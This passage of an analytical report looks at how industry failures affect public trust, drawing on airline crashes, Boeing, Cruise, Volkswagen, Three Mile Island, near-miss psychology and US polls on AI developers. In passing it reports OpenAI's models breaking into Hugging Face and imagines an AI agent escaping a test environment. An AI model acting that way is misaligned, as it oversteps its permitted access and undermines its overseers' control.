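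The number of deaths seems to determine which effect is larger. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* found that rivals' share prices fell after disasters with many deaths but rose after those with few. In Taiwan, demand for other airlines fell temporarily by 5%. Airline size also matters, at least in the United States. *Mutual forbearance representativeness heuristic and airline safety* examined crashes there from 1984 to 1997 and found that when a large airline had a crash, passengers did not switch to other large airlines, but small airlines lost passengers.

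If AI followed the same pattern as air accidents, a harmless blunder by one developer would send some customers to its rivals, and only a disaster would hurt the whole industry. In the toy recalls, by contrast, companies lost sales without an obvious disaster. One explanation is that people see a crash as one airline's failure but saw lead paint as a practice common to the whole industry.

The small effect on passengers may be a reasonable response to the evidence. Rose points out that a sensible passenger never expected the risk to be zero, so one crash may reveal little about an airline (a likelihood ratio close to 1). But passengers who never notice safety records would behave the same way, and bookings alone aren't enough to tell the two groups apart. A small drop in chatbot use after an embarrassing failure would be just as ambiguous.

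### The Boeing door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused emergency exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody was sitting beside it and nobody died, but eight people had minor injuries. Investigators found that workers at Boeing had removed four bolts during a repair and that nobody had put them back. Boeing could not produce any paperwork for the job. This near miss had a mundane cause and is the closest case in aviation to an AI company's clerical blunder, though it was far more dangerous.

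The FAA grounded nearly 200 planes of the same type for inspection. United cancelled 270 flights and Alaska 330 over the weekend alone (Manthey, Beyer and colleagues, 2025, *The "Blowout Effect"*). The FAA also capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month until October 2025. Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks in the FAA's production audit, and the agency gave the company 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its quality control.

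Passengers reacted less. In a poll later that month by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, about seven in ten American adults said planes were a safe way to travel, roughly the same as for cars and trains. That figure doesn't measure change, so it doesn't show how many people the accident had worried. The travel site Kayak reported a fifteenfold increase in use of its filter for excluding 737 MAX flights, but did not say how many people had used it before. Alaska Airlines said that some customers had booked elsewhere, but that its results for February and March still beat the expectations it had set before the grounding. American airports screened a record 904 million passengers that year.

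Investors reacted more. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) covers eight nonfatal events in the first half of 2024, including the door plug accident and the preliminary official report on it. Relative to the prices predicted from the rest of the market, Boeing's shares lost an average of 6.3% over the seven trading days around each event, while Airbus and Embraer gained 3.9% and 3.6%. Around the door plug accident, Boeing lost about 11% and Airbus gained 8.5%. The averages count the same fall in Boeing's shares more than once, because three of the events happened between 7 and 11 March and their seven-day periods overlap.

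The two studies found different results for airlines. Cró and colleagues found no significant overall effect on 55 airlines around the world, although those with many Boeing planes lost value. Manthey and colleagues looked only at the week after the door plug accident and found that all nine American airlines in their sample underperformed the stock market, by an average of 7.2%. They attribute this to the accident and say no other relevant news appeared that week, but Delta lowered its profit forecast that Friday and airline shares fell sharply. Their result is therefore weak evidence of spillover. Cró and colleagues' finding is more believable, and it resembles the pattern in toy sales because the airlines most exposed to Boeing suffered most. Even there, some of the loss may have come from expected groundings and late deliveries rather than damaged trust.

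Boeing's history affected how people interpreted the accident. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 had killed 346 people, and Boeing had admitted in 2021 that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved. An agreement that shielded the company from prosecution had two days left when the door plug blew out. The Justice Department later said Boeing had breached that agreement.

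Three days before the door plug accident, a Japan Airlines Airbus collided with a coast guard plane in Tokyo and was destroyed by fire. Five people on the smaller plane died, but everyone on the Airbus escaped. Owens (2024) discussed both accidents for the investment research firm Morningstar in *Boeing Shares Slide 11% as Accidents Spook Investors* and concluded that the "gravest injury" was to Boeing's reputation. The Airbus accident was much worse, but it was not evidence about how Airbus builds planes, whereas the missing bolts fitted what people already believed about Boeing.

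Bias could explain this, because a person who already thinks poorly of a company may interpret any new mistake as confirmation. But earlier failures can also make a new one more informative. Boeing had promised to improve after the crashes, so a failure in its factory was evidence that it hadn't, and the audit supported that conclusion.

### Cruise and the driverless-car industry

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

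Cruise's initial public account emphasised the human driver and left out the dragging. When its staff met officials the next day, they tried to show the full video instead of describing what happened, but a poor internet connection interfered. They did not point out the dragging, although more than 100 Cruise employees knew about it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

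Within two months, the chief executive had resigned and Cruise had announced layoffs of about a quarter of its staff. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the company had intended to mislead them. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the accident. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month, citing growing competition and the time and money needed.

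Much of the damage came from what Cruise left out. A human driver had caused the first collision, and people could have treated Cruise's part in the accident as a competence violation. The omission made it look like an integrity violation, which gave officials a reason to doubt everything else the company told them. We can't say exactly how much difference the omission made, because the department also had safety concerns and we don't know what it would have done if Cruise had been open from the start.

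Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept growing. California delayed Waymo's application to expand in February 2024, then approved it two weeks later. Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. Some of that growth came from adding cars and cities and from having one less competitor, so it doesn't reflect trust alone.

Surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA) give a better idea of general opinion. In early 2023, 68% of American drivers said they were afraid of fully self-driving cars. The figure was 66% a year later, after the Cruise accident, and 61% in 2025. By contrast, fear of riding in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona that year.

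The two accidents differ in several ways, so comparing them can't prove why one had a larger effect. The 2018 accident killed someone, and few Americans had any experience of the technology then. By 2023, people in San Francisco could ride in a Waymo and judge for themselves, and the state had suspended one company while allowing another to continue. Most Americans may also have already been too nervous about self-driving cars for another accident to make them much more nervous.

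### When an industry has one reputation

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing thousands of people. Other chemical companies' share prices fell too. Accounting researchers Walter Blacconiere and Dennis Patten later found smaller losses among companies that had told investors more about their environmental risks before the leak. Investors may have taken this openness as a sign that the companies were prepared for tighter regulation.

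American chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental commitments that their trade association adopted in 1988. In a 2008 study, the management researchers Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that an accident at one chemical company reduced the value of others, especially similar ones. This effect shrank after the industry introduced Responsible Care.

It isn't clear that the programme made plants any safer. In 2000, King and Michael Lenox found that its members were reducing their pollution no faster than other chemical companies, and possibly more slowly. The early programme had no real penalties for members that did nothing. A shared code can therefore protect an industry's reputation without improving its conduct. If AI developers signed a similar code and the public became calmer about their failures, that would not be evidence that their safeguards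 had improved.

Volkswagen's emissions scandal is an example of spillover caused by dishonesty. In September 2015 American regulators revealed that the company had installed software that reduced its diesel cars' emissions during tests but not on the road. The economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues used a model of car demand to estimate that the scandal cost other German manufacturers about 105,000 sales in the United States. Most of the loss came from damage to the reputation of German cars in general, although BMW and Mercedes-Benz were not part of the scheme. Drivers could not see the pollution, though it harmed people's health, so buyers were reacting mainly to the deception.

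### The Hindenburg warning

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, warned in February 2026 that AI could suffer a disaster like that of the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned in 1937, killing 36 people. He told the Guardian that commercial pressure was pushing companies to release AI before testing it properly, and that one dramatic failure could destroy confidence in the technology worldwide. His hypothetical examples included a deadly software update to self-driving cars and an AI-assisted attack that grounded the world's airlines.

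Wooldridge was worried about serious disasters, not silly answers from chatbots, but his warning is still relevant. If one failure can destroy confidence in a whole technology, developers have reason to fear even small failures that suggest a serious one could happen. However, few of the cases above show trust collapsing suddenly and permanently. Passengers returned to the DC-10 within weeks, chemical companies survived Bhopal, and people kept buying German cars. Driverless taxis expanded after Cruise failed.

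The Hindenburg fire ended passenger travel by airship, but it is a less straightforward example than it seems, because the industry already had a long record of disasters and a better competitor was emerging. Britain had abandoned its large airships after the R101 crashed in 1930 and killed 48 people, and the US Navy had lost the Akron, with 73 deaths, in 1933. Aeroplanes were improving rapidly, and Pan American was flying passengers across the Pacific by 1936 and across the Atlantic from 1939.

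Nuclear power gives Wooldridge's argument more support. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It caused no known deaths, yet it helped turn Americans against nuclear power, and more than thirty years passed before regulators approved construction of another new reactor. Here too, the accident was not the only cause. Orders for reactors had already collapsed in the 1970s because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly.

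In both cases a frightening accident sped up the decline of a technology that already had economic problems and that customers could replace. AI in late 2026 is growing, and for many tasks the obvious replacement for one company's AI is another company's. A single disaster therefore seems more likely to bring bans on particular uses and tighter regulation than to make people abandon AI. This prediction is weak because none of the earlier technologies could do as much damage as the worst AI catastrophes that developers describe.

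### What makes a failure spread

Similarity has the strongest support of any explanation for spillover. The evidence comes from toy and car sales, chemical companies' share prices, and experiments, including those on algorithms described earlier. Spillover depends on whether people think the products have the same fault. A chatbot's silly mistake should therefore hurt rival companies more than a leak does, unless people come to believe that all AI companies are careless.

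A history of failures makes people take a small one more seriously, as happened to Boeing. The evidence for this is a single case and some suggestive timing, and we can't know how people would have reacted to the January 2024 accident if Boeing had never had a fatal 737 MAX crash. The principle is still plausible, and if it holds, the reaction to an AI company's next leak will depend partly on whether its previous explanations turned out to be true.

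Concealment did great damage to Cruise and Volkswagen, but the damage spread to other companies only in Volkswagen's case. Other driverless-car companies may have escaped because the omission was so clearly Cruise's own. Buyers had long regarded German engineering as a quality that the country's carmakers shared, and the Volkswagen scandal made them doubt it.

The role of regulators is the hardest to judge. A visible regulator can make things worse for the company at fault. McDonnell Douglas, which made the DC-10, lost about 10% of its value after a 1979 crash in Chicago killed 273 people, and another 10% when the FAA grounded the plane. Other airlines that flew DC-10s lost 2.9% when the grounding began, while airlines without them were unaffected. By grounding one type of plane, the FAA effectively told everyone which planes to worry about. California did something similar when it suspended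 Cruise and let Waymo continue.

Toy buyers had less help, because the safety commission relied mainly on recalling toys after they had gone on sale, and Congress did not pass a law to strengthen toy safety until 2008. Parents knew which toys had failed but couldn't tell which of the others were safe. This suggests that spillover is worse when no trusted authority can confirm which other products are safe, but toys differ from planes in many other ways, and none of these studies tested the effect of a regulator directly. No regulator has decades of experience in withdrawing AI systems and clearing them to return, as the FAA has with planes.

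### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most of these failures killed or injured people, or could have, so the size of their effects can't be carried over to trivial AI failures, such as a chatbot miscounting letters. For example, a 1% drop in an airline's annual traffic after a fatal crash doesn't mean that a chatbot's spelling mistake would have no effect, because users can see a chatbot's mistakes for themselves every day, while most passengers never experience a crash.

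Buyers could also consult a safety record. Millions of flights land safely, and that record can outweigh the news of one crash. AI has no comparable record for catastrophes. Years without a catastrophe may mean that the safeguards work, that the models were too weak to need them, or that the world has been lucky.

This difference is real but smaller than it looks. Savage points out that passengers can see crashes but not the underlying level of safety, which even the airline can't measure precisely. An airline that becomes careless may save money for several years before crashes visibly increase. Passengers therefore rely partly on inspectors and on the airline's own interest in staying in business. People judging an AI developer's safeguards are in a similar position, but have fewer inspectors to rely on.

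Customers can also protect themselves from a bad toy or a dangerous airline by choosing another, but switching chatbots won't protect them from an AI catastrophe. Someone who stops using a chatbot because they doubt its maker's safeguards against biological weapons is in just as much danger as before, and has lost a useful chatbot. People with such doubts may sensibly keep using it while believing none of the company's assurances, so steady sales after a scandal are very weak evidence that the public believes a developer's safeguards will work.

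## When does a harmless failure reassure people?

Sales records show how many buyers leave after a failure, but not how it affects the beliefs of those who stay. Some may become more afraid, while others may decide the danger was exaggerated because nothing terrible happened. Researchers have found evidence of both reactions. Studies of near misses, many of them about hurricanes, find that people often feel safer after a lucky escape. Studies of risk perception, many about nuclear power, find that an accident that kills nobody can cause more alarm than one that kills dozens.

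### Lucky escapes that look like successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. They and Peter Madsen described the case in a 2011 Harvard Business Review article. Chris, a fictional manager who was short of time, had skipped the investigation of a possible design flaw in an unmanned spacecraft. In the near-miss version, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the sun happened to be where the spacecraft could keep sending data. In the failure version, the sun was in the wrong place and the mission was lost.

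Chris, the manager, made the same decisions in every version, but participants rated Chris about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and significantly worse after the failure. Both students and people who worked on real space missions made this mistake.

In further experiments, people who knew of an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these people felt less at risk, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A survey about AI that measured only probability estimates could therefore miss the effect. Someone might give the same probability of catastrophe before and after a harmless failure but worry less afterward and support fewer precautions.

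Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) tested the same idea on household decisions in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. Both the general public and people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters were less likely to buy flood insurance after reading about an earlier near miss. In a second study, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane, and the near miss had a strong effect even when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage. In Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, Dillon explains that people may know chance saved them, yet come to see a good outcome as "more of a sure thing".

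### Two ways to describe the same escape

The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people made riskier decisions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise.

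The oil-drilling case was clearly modeled on the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In their Harvard Business Review article, Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen wrote that dozens of wells in the Gulf of Mexico had minor blowouts in the two decades before that explosion. Luck kept those wells from exploding, such as a favorable wind or nobody welding near the leak. The industry took each near miss as a sign that its methods worked.

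In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the two types "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. People who read about a vulnerable near miss took more precautions than people who read about a resilient one. That comparison doesn't show that they took more than people who had heard of no near miss, so a frightening description may only cancel the false comfort.

These experiments used invented situations, and the evidence from real ones is weaker. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (2023), de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues interviewed 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida over five days in 2019, while forecasters thought the hurricane might hit the state. It turned away, and several months later 255 of them answered the questions again. Their average worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4 (p = 0.017), but their concern about the consequences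 and their estimates of the probability of a flood and the repair bill had not changed significantly.

This looks like Dillon and Tinsley's result, in which feelings changed but probability estimates did not. However, people worry more while a hurricane is approaching, and the survey has no measurement from before the threat, so the drop may only be a return to normal. It is also one significant result among four. If the four measures were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 7% of the time.

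People's behavior during an earlier emergency gives even less support to the idea that escaping harm makes them careless. In 1996 many South Carolinians evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Dillon reports that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found these unnecessary evacuations had little influence on who left when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

*Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a survey of agriculture students in Ireland, found that the 106 students who had had a close call on a farm in the past year were more likely than others to consider farm work risky, not less. About 91% of them rated the general risk to themselves as high. This may be because students with dangerous jobs have more close calls and also know that their jobs are dangerous. But the kind of close call may also matter, because a person who has just jumped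 clear of a tractor knows what almost happened, while a resident whose street stayed dry may have nothing frightening to remember.

### When an escape is good evidence

Feeling safer after an escape is sometimes reasonable. In the evacuation experiment, the researchers told participants how likely the hurricane was to do damage, so an earlier lucky escape gave them no reason to feel safer. Outside an experiment, people seldom know the probability. If hundreds of small leaks at a plant have never caused an explosion, that is some evidence that small leaks rarely cause one.

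AI developers and the public are in this position. Suppose an observer thinks that a months-long gap in a filter on weapons advice has either a 1% or a 20% chance of leading to a serious attack, and considers the two figures equally likely. The observer's average estimate is then 10.5%. Learning of a gap that did no harm should lower that estimate, but only to about 9.5%, because a harmless outcome had a 99% chance if the low figure is right and still had an 80% chance if the high one is.

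The observer has also learned that gaps happen. If the news doubles the expected number of gaps from one to two every ten years, the expected rate of serious attacks rises from about 1% to 1.9% a year. The harmless outcome is slightly reassuring, but the evidence that gaps are more frequent outweighs it. Someone who thinks "there was a gap and nothing happened" may consider only the harmless outcome.

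Why a failure caused no harm also matters. If a second layer of monitoring would have caught anyone who exploited the gap, the lack of harm is evidence that the safeguards work together, but it is evidence of very little if nobody happened to try. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart without an explanation from the developer, because the outcome is the same.

### Blunders that were never close to disaster

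Most trivial failures are not near misses. When a chatbot miscounts the letters in "blueberry", worse luck would not have turned the mistake into a catastrophe. The near-miss experiments all involved a hazard that could have killed people or destroyed something expensive, so their results don't apply directly to trivial failures.

The tendency to judge decisions by their outcomes probably carries over to AI companies. A company that leaks its own source code and suffers little for it may look much like a careful one, just as Chris looked like a good manager. This applies best to company slips, which involve a decision or procedure that people can judge. The harmless outcome might also reassure the company's own staff, who decide whether to change the procedure. Airlines had the same problem with near misses whose danger was not obvious.

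Repetition may have a similar effect. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research on residents who came through California's 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake without much damage. They tended to assume that later earthquakes would also do them little harm, which the researchers called normalization bias. People who see a harmless AI blunder every week could similarly start to treat AI failures in general as harmless. This extension of the earthquake result is plausible, but generalising from spelling mistakes to weapons filters is a much larger jump than generalising from one earthquake to another.

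The advice to describe a near miss as a disaster that almost happened does not suit most product errors, because the description would be false. A campaigner who called the blueberry answer a narrow escape would mislead people. The description can be accurate for a gap in a weapons filter or an AI agent that breaks out of a test. OpenAI used it when it called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Anthropic's statement that its code leak exposed no sensitive customer data was closer to the reassuring description, and may also have been accurate. A company can therefore influence how worried people are without saying anything untrue.

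### Small accidents that cause great alarm

A harmless failure does not always reassure people. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, argued that the social effects of an accident depend on both the damage and what the accident seems to reveal. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can have enormous social effects if people see it as a sign of worse to come.

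Slovic based this idea of signal value on surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards. Two groups of characteristics explained most of the differences between hazards. One was dread, which included a lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. The other was how unknown the hazard seemed, which included being new, invisible or slow to show its effects. People were most likely to see an accident as a warning when they both dreaded the hazard and considered it unknown.

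Slovic's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It caused no known deaths, but he wrote that no other accident in American history had been so costly to society. Its effects included stricter regulation, more opposition to nuclear power and greater use of costlier energy. He thought it might also have made people more hostile to other complex technologies, such as genetic engineering.

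Some of this alarm had a sound basis. In 1975 a government study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen had estimated the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American power reactors had run for very roughly 500 reactor-years by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island. The probability of at least one core melting in that time was about 2.5% if the estimate was right, and about 22% if the true risk was ten times higher. Part of the core at Three Mile Island did melt, and a melted core was about nine times as likely under the higher risk. An accident can therefore be strong evidence against a safety assurance even if it kills nobody.

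After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry could say that the containment building had worked, because very little radiation escaped even though the core melted. This resilient reading was partly right. Someone weighing the evidence could have concluded that meltdowns were more common than promised but that containment was fairly good. Many frightened people probably never considered how often meltdowns happen separately from how well containment works. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident, and the authorities gave confusing information while about 140,000 people left their homes.

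AI fits only part of Slovic's description. It is new, even experts do not fully understand how it works, and its own developers say it could cause a catastrophe. But more than a billion people use it, and many of them see it make small mistakes all the time, so a chatbot's wrong answer may have little signal value for them. An AI agent that escapes from a test environment should have a much higher signal value because it is unfamiliar to almost everyone. Both predictions are inferred from research on other technologies, and the surveys in that research asked people to imagine accidents instead of following their reactions to real ones.

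### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

In 1993 Slovic proposed that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. He asked 103 college students to imagine 45 pieces of news about a nuclear power plant near their home, and to rate how much each would raise or lower their trust in its management. Bad news had much larger effects than good news. One of the few pieces of good news with a powerful effect was that local citizens and environmentalists would form an advisory board with the legal authority to shut the plant down.

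Bayes' rule predicts some asymmetry between losing and regaining confidence, even for an unbiased observer. With the earlier illustrative numbers, an observer would need between four and five years without a slip to regain the confidence lost after one leak. Unusual good news, such as the power to shut down a plant, can also be very informative.

Mathew White and Richard Eiser reported in 2005 that the asymmetry Slovic found was stronger for specific events than for general policies, and stronger for hazards that seemed more dangerous. Some of that asymmetry may therefore have arisen because bad news tends to be specific (a valve failed on Tuesday), while good news is often vague (the company takes safety seriously).

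In a 2004 study, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain to examine the role of prior beliefs about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect on trust than good news, but the size of the difference depended on what people already thought of the food, and British opinion was mostly negative at the time. People give more weight to news that fits their existing view, so bad news will seem more powerful on average in a sceptical population.

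This helps explain how two people can disagree more about an AI company after reading about the same leak, because a critic sees another example of carelessness where an admirer sees a harmless slip. But the asymmetry principle concerns trust in managers, so it does not cover the capability inference.

### Blunders that make people likeable

A mistake can even improve someone's image. In 1966 the psychologist Elliot Aronson and two colleagues played 48 male students a recording of a person trying out for a quiz team. The contestant was either outstanding, with 92% of the answers right, or mediocre, with 30% right. In half of the recordings the contestant also spilled coffee on a new suit. The students then rated how much they liked the contestant:

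| Contestant | No accident | Spilled coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 20.8 | 30.2 |
| Mediocre | 17.8 | −2.5 |

The accident made the outstanding contestant more likeable and the mediocre one much less likeable. Psychologists call this the pratfall effect, and usually explain it by saying that a small blunder makes an impressive person seem more human. The effect is not very robust. In 1970 Aronson, Robert Helmreich and James LeFan found it among men with average self-esteem, but not among those with high or low self-esteem.

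Mistakes can make robots more likable too. Nicole Mirnig and colleagues (2017) had 45 people answer a small humanoid robot's questions and follow its instructions for building things from Lego. Those whose robot made mistakes liked it more than those whose robot made none, and they did not rate it significantly less intelligent.

Liking a machine is different from trusting it with something important. In an experiment by Maha Salem and colleagues (2015), 40 people visited a house with a robot that behaved either correctly or erratically. They rated the erratic robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but most still followed its requests, even odd ones such as pouring orange juice into a potted plant.

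In an experiment at Georgia Tech, Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead 26 people to a meeting room, and for half of them it navigated badly. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 people followed the robot instead of leaving by the door they had come in through, including those who had seen it fail a few minutes earlier. Participants may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger.

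The pratfall effect is therefore a poor reason for a developer to welcome embarrassing failures. Spilling coffee has nothing to do with general knowledge, so it gave the students no reason to doubt the contestant's ability. A miscounted letter or a leak, however, is a failure of the developer's own product or procedures. Even if people find a clumsy chatbot endearing, that doesn't show they believe its maker's safeguards will hold. Their willingness to rely on it isn't good evidence of that belief either, because the robot experiments suggest that people may rely on a machine they have rated as unreliable.

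### What makes the difference

Together, these findings give a rough guide to how people are likely to react, though the evidence often doesn't justify those reactions.

| Feature of the failure | Pushes towards reassurance | Pushes towards alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Why nobody was hurt | People credit skill or a safeguard | People credit luck |
| What could have happened | Hard to picture | Easy to picture |
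| The technology | Familiar and apparently understood | New, dreaded and poorly understood |
| Earlier promises | The developer had admitted such failures were likely | The developer had said they would almost never happen |
| Existing opinion of the developer | Favourable | Unfavourable |
| Similar failures in the past | Many, all harmless | At least one that did serious harm |

The first three rows have the best evidence, although none of it concerns AI developers' safety claims. The row on earlier promises is based mostly on the reasoning about Three Mile Island.

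The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's weapons filter has some features that raise public alarm and others that lower it. The technology is new and the feared outcome is terrible, but the gap was invisible, its cause was technical, and most people would struggle to picture how close it came to helping anyone build a weapon. A rude or ridiculous chatbot answer is easier to see and share, so the public could be least alarmed by the failures that provide the most evidence about the safeguards.

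## Has public trust in AI developers moved with failures?

Most Americans distrust AI developers, and polls from before and after well-known blunders show little change attributable to them. Americans became gloomier about AI between 2025 and 2026, but their answers suggest this was more because of jobs than silly mistakes. The clearest reaction to a single failure comes from a few focus groups, whose participants heard about a serious break-in, not a trivial error.

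### How little trust there is to lose

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 74% of American adults had "not so much" trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies, while only 3% had a lot. It also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month came closer to measuring views on safeguards. In it, 73% of adults worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). But respondents could have taken "serious harm" to mean lost jobs or damage to children as easily as a biological attack.

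When people say they distrust AI leaders, it isn't clear which leaders they have in mind. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found in early October that 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and 83% with Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were much better known, and more than half of Americans viewed each unfavourably. If people are mostly thinking of Musk and Zuckerberg, a leak at Anthropic will hardly affect their answers.

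Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about Anthropic, which was then in a public dispute with the US government over the safety of a new model. Asked "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?", 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, but the other 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Only 51% of the sample had heard of Claude.

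The two-to-one result is therefore weaker than it sounds. It also reflects party politics, since Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). People who distrust both options can still pick the one they distrust less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

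Some of the distrust probably has little to do with AI. In the Verasight survey, 37% said AI companies do more harm than good and 27% said the opposite. Oil and gas companies did slightly worse, at 40% to 25%, and social media companies much worse, at 51% to 16%. Asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed, 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. These are doubts about the companies' motives, and eliminating embarrassing chatbot errors would not remove them.

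In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. This is consistent with disbelief in the companies' assurances but doesn't prove it, because people who trust a company may still want someone else to check its work.

### Pessimism grew, but doubts about accuracy did not

Trend tables from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) show how opinion changed over a year that included two of the best-known trivial failures. GPT-5 miscounted the b's in "blueberry" in August 2025, and the car wash question spread in February 2026.

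| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 22% | 21% |
| Can hardly ever trust it | 24% | 27% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% | 55% |
| AI's developers don't represent my interests | 37% | 47% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |

Trust in AI's information barely changed as pessimism grew, which suggests that embarrassing answers didn't cause the pessimism, since they most directly cast doubt on AI's accuracy. Few people had much of this trust to lose, but the share who could hardly ever trust AI could have grown a lot, and it rose by only 3 points, which could easily be sampling error. The 14-point rise in expected job losses is a more likely explanation for the pessimism, though the poll doesn't prove that either.

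Many of the new pessimists may previously have had no opinion. The share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points, while the share expecting more good fell by only 4. The rest of the increase came from a drop in the share who didn't answer or didn't know.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a longer period. Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose gradually over the two years to 2025, even though Google's AI told users in 2024 to put glue on pizza. It then fell from 31% to 27% in 2026, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. The question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and shops, so the results are only indirect evidence of trust in the companies that build it.

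Gallup also found that the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people fell between 2023 and 2026, by 7 percentage points for driving a car, 6 for giving financial advice and 5 for giving medical advice. If viral mistakes lowered people's opinion of AI's abilities during those years, something else, most likely the improvement in AI itself, raised it by more.

A low opinion of AI's abilities also doesn't seem to stop people worrying about catastrophe. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how AI would compare with professionals at various jobs in ten years. Only 28% of those asked about scientific research expected AI to be better than people at it. Since 73% were concerned about human survival in the September poll, this implies that at least 45% of adults were concerned without expecting AI to outdo scientists within a decade. That figure is rough because the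 two polls had different samples and took place months apart. But it suggests that developers can't count on silly mistakes to calm the public, because many people's fears don't depend on AI being highly capable.

### Before and after the failures of 2026

The best before-and-after evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which interviewed 1,241 people twice. The first round ended on 20 March 2026, six days before the news that Anthropic had exposed its unpublished files. The second ran from mid-June to 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Both of Anthropic's March leaks happened between the two rounds, but most of the news about the summer's break-ins came after the second.

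The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42% to 39%, which is not statistically significant. Among the people interviewed twice, the average change was −1.4 points (95% confidence interval −5.1 to +2.3). A large turn against AI is therefore unlikely. The leaks could still have had a small effect, or a larger one that good news about AI offset.

The same survey did find a shift in opinion about data centres. The share of Americans who opposed new ones in their own area rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Public opinion can therefore turn against part of the AI industry that quickly, but in this case the issue was something that might be built near people's homes.

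Annenberg did not ask whether people trusted Anthropic or any developer's safeguards. Someone who read about the leaks could have lost all confidence in Anthropic's security and still expected AI to be good for the country.

A longer interval, from March to September, included both the leaks and the public disclosures about the summer's security incidents. The Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March, according to EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026), so it finished just before the first leak. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives fell from 55% in that poll to 53% by the end of September. The question is a poor measure of trust in safeguards, because an AI that breaks into another company's computers doesn't make most people's daily lives worse.

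Other polls moved in opposite directions from month to month. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March, International Business Times reported. A 3-point rise is statistically significant only if each poll has about 2,000 respondents or more. Navigator Research found that unfavourable views of AI fell from 51% in September to 45% in early October, while favourable views rose from 42% to 46%. Views improved despite news of leading AI figures calling for slower development and warning of AI's dangers.

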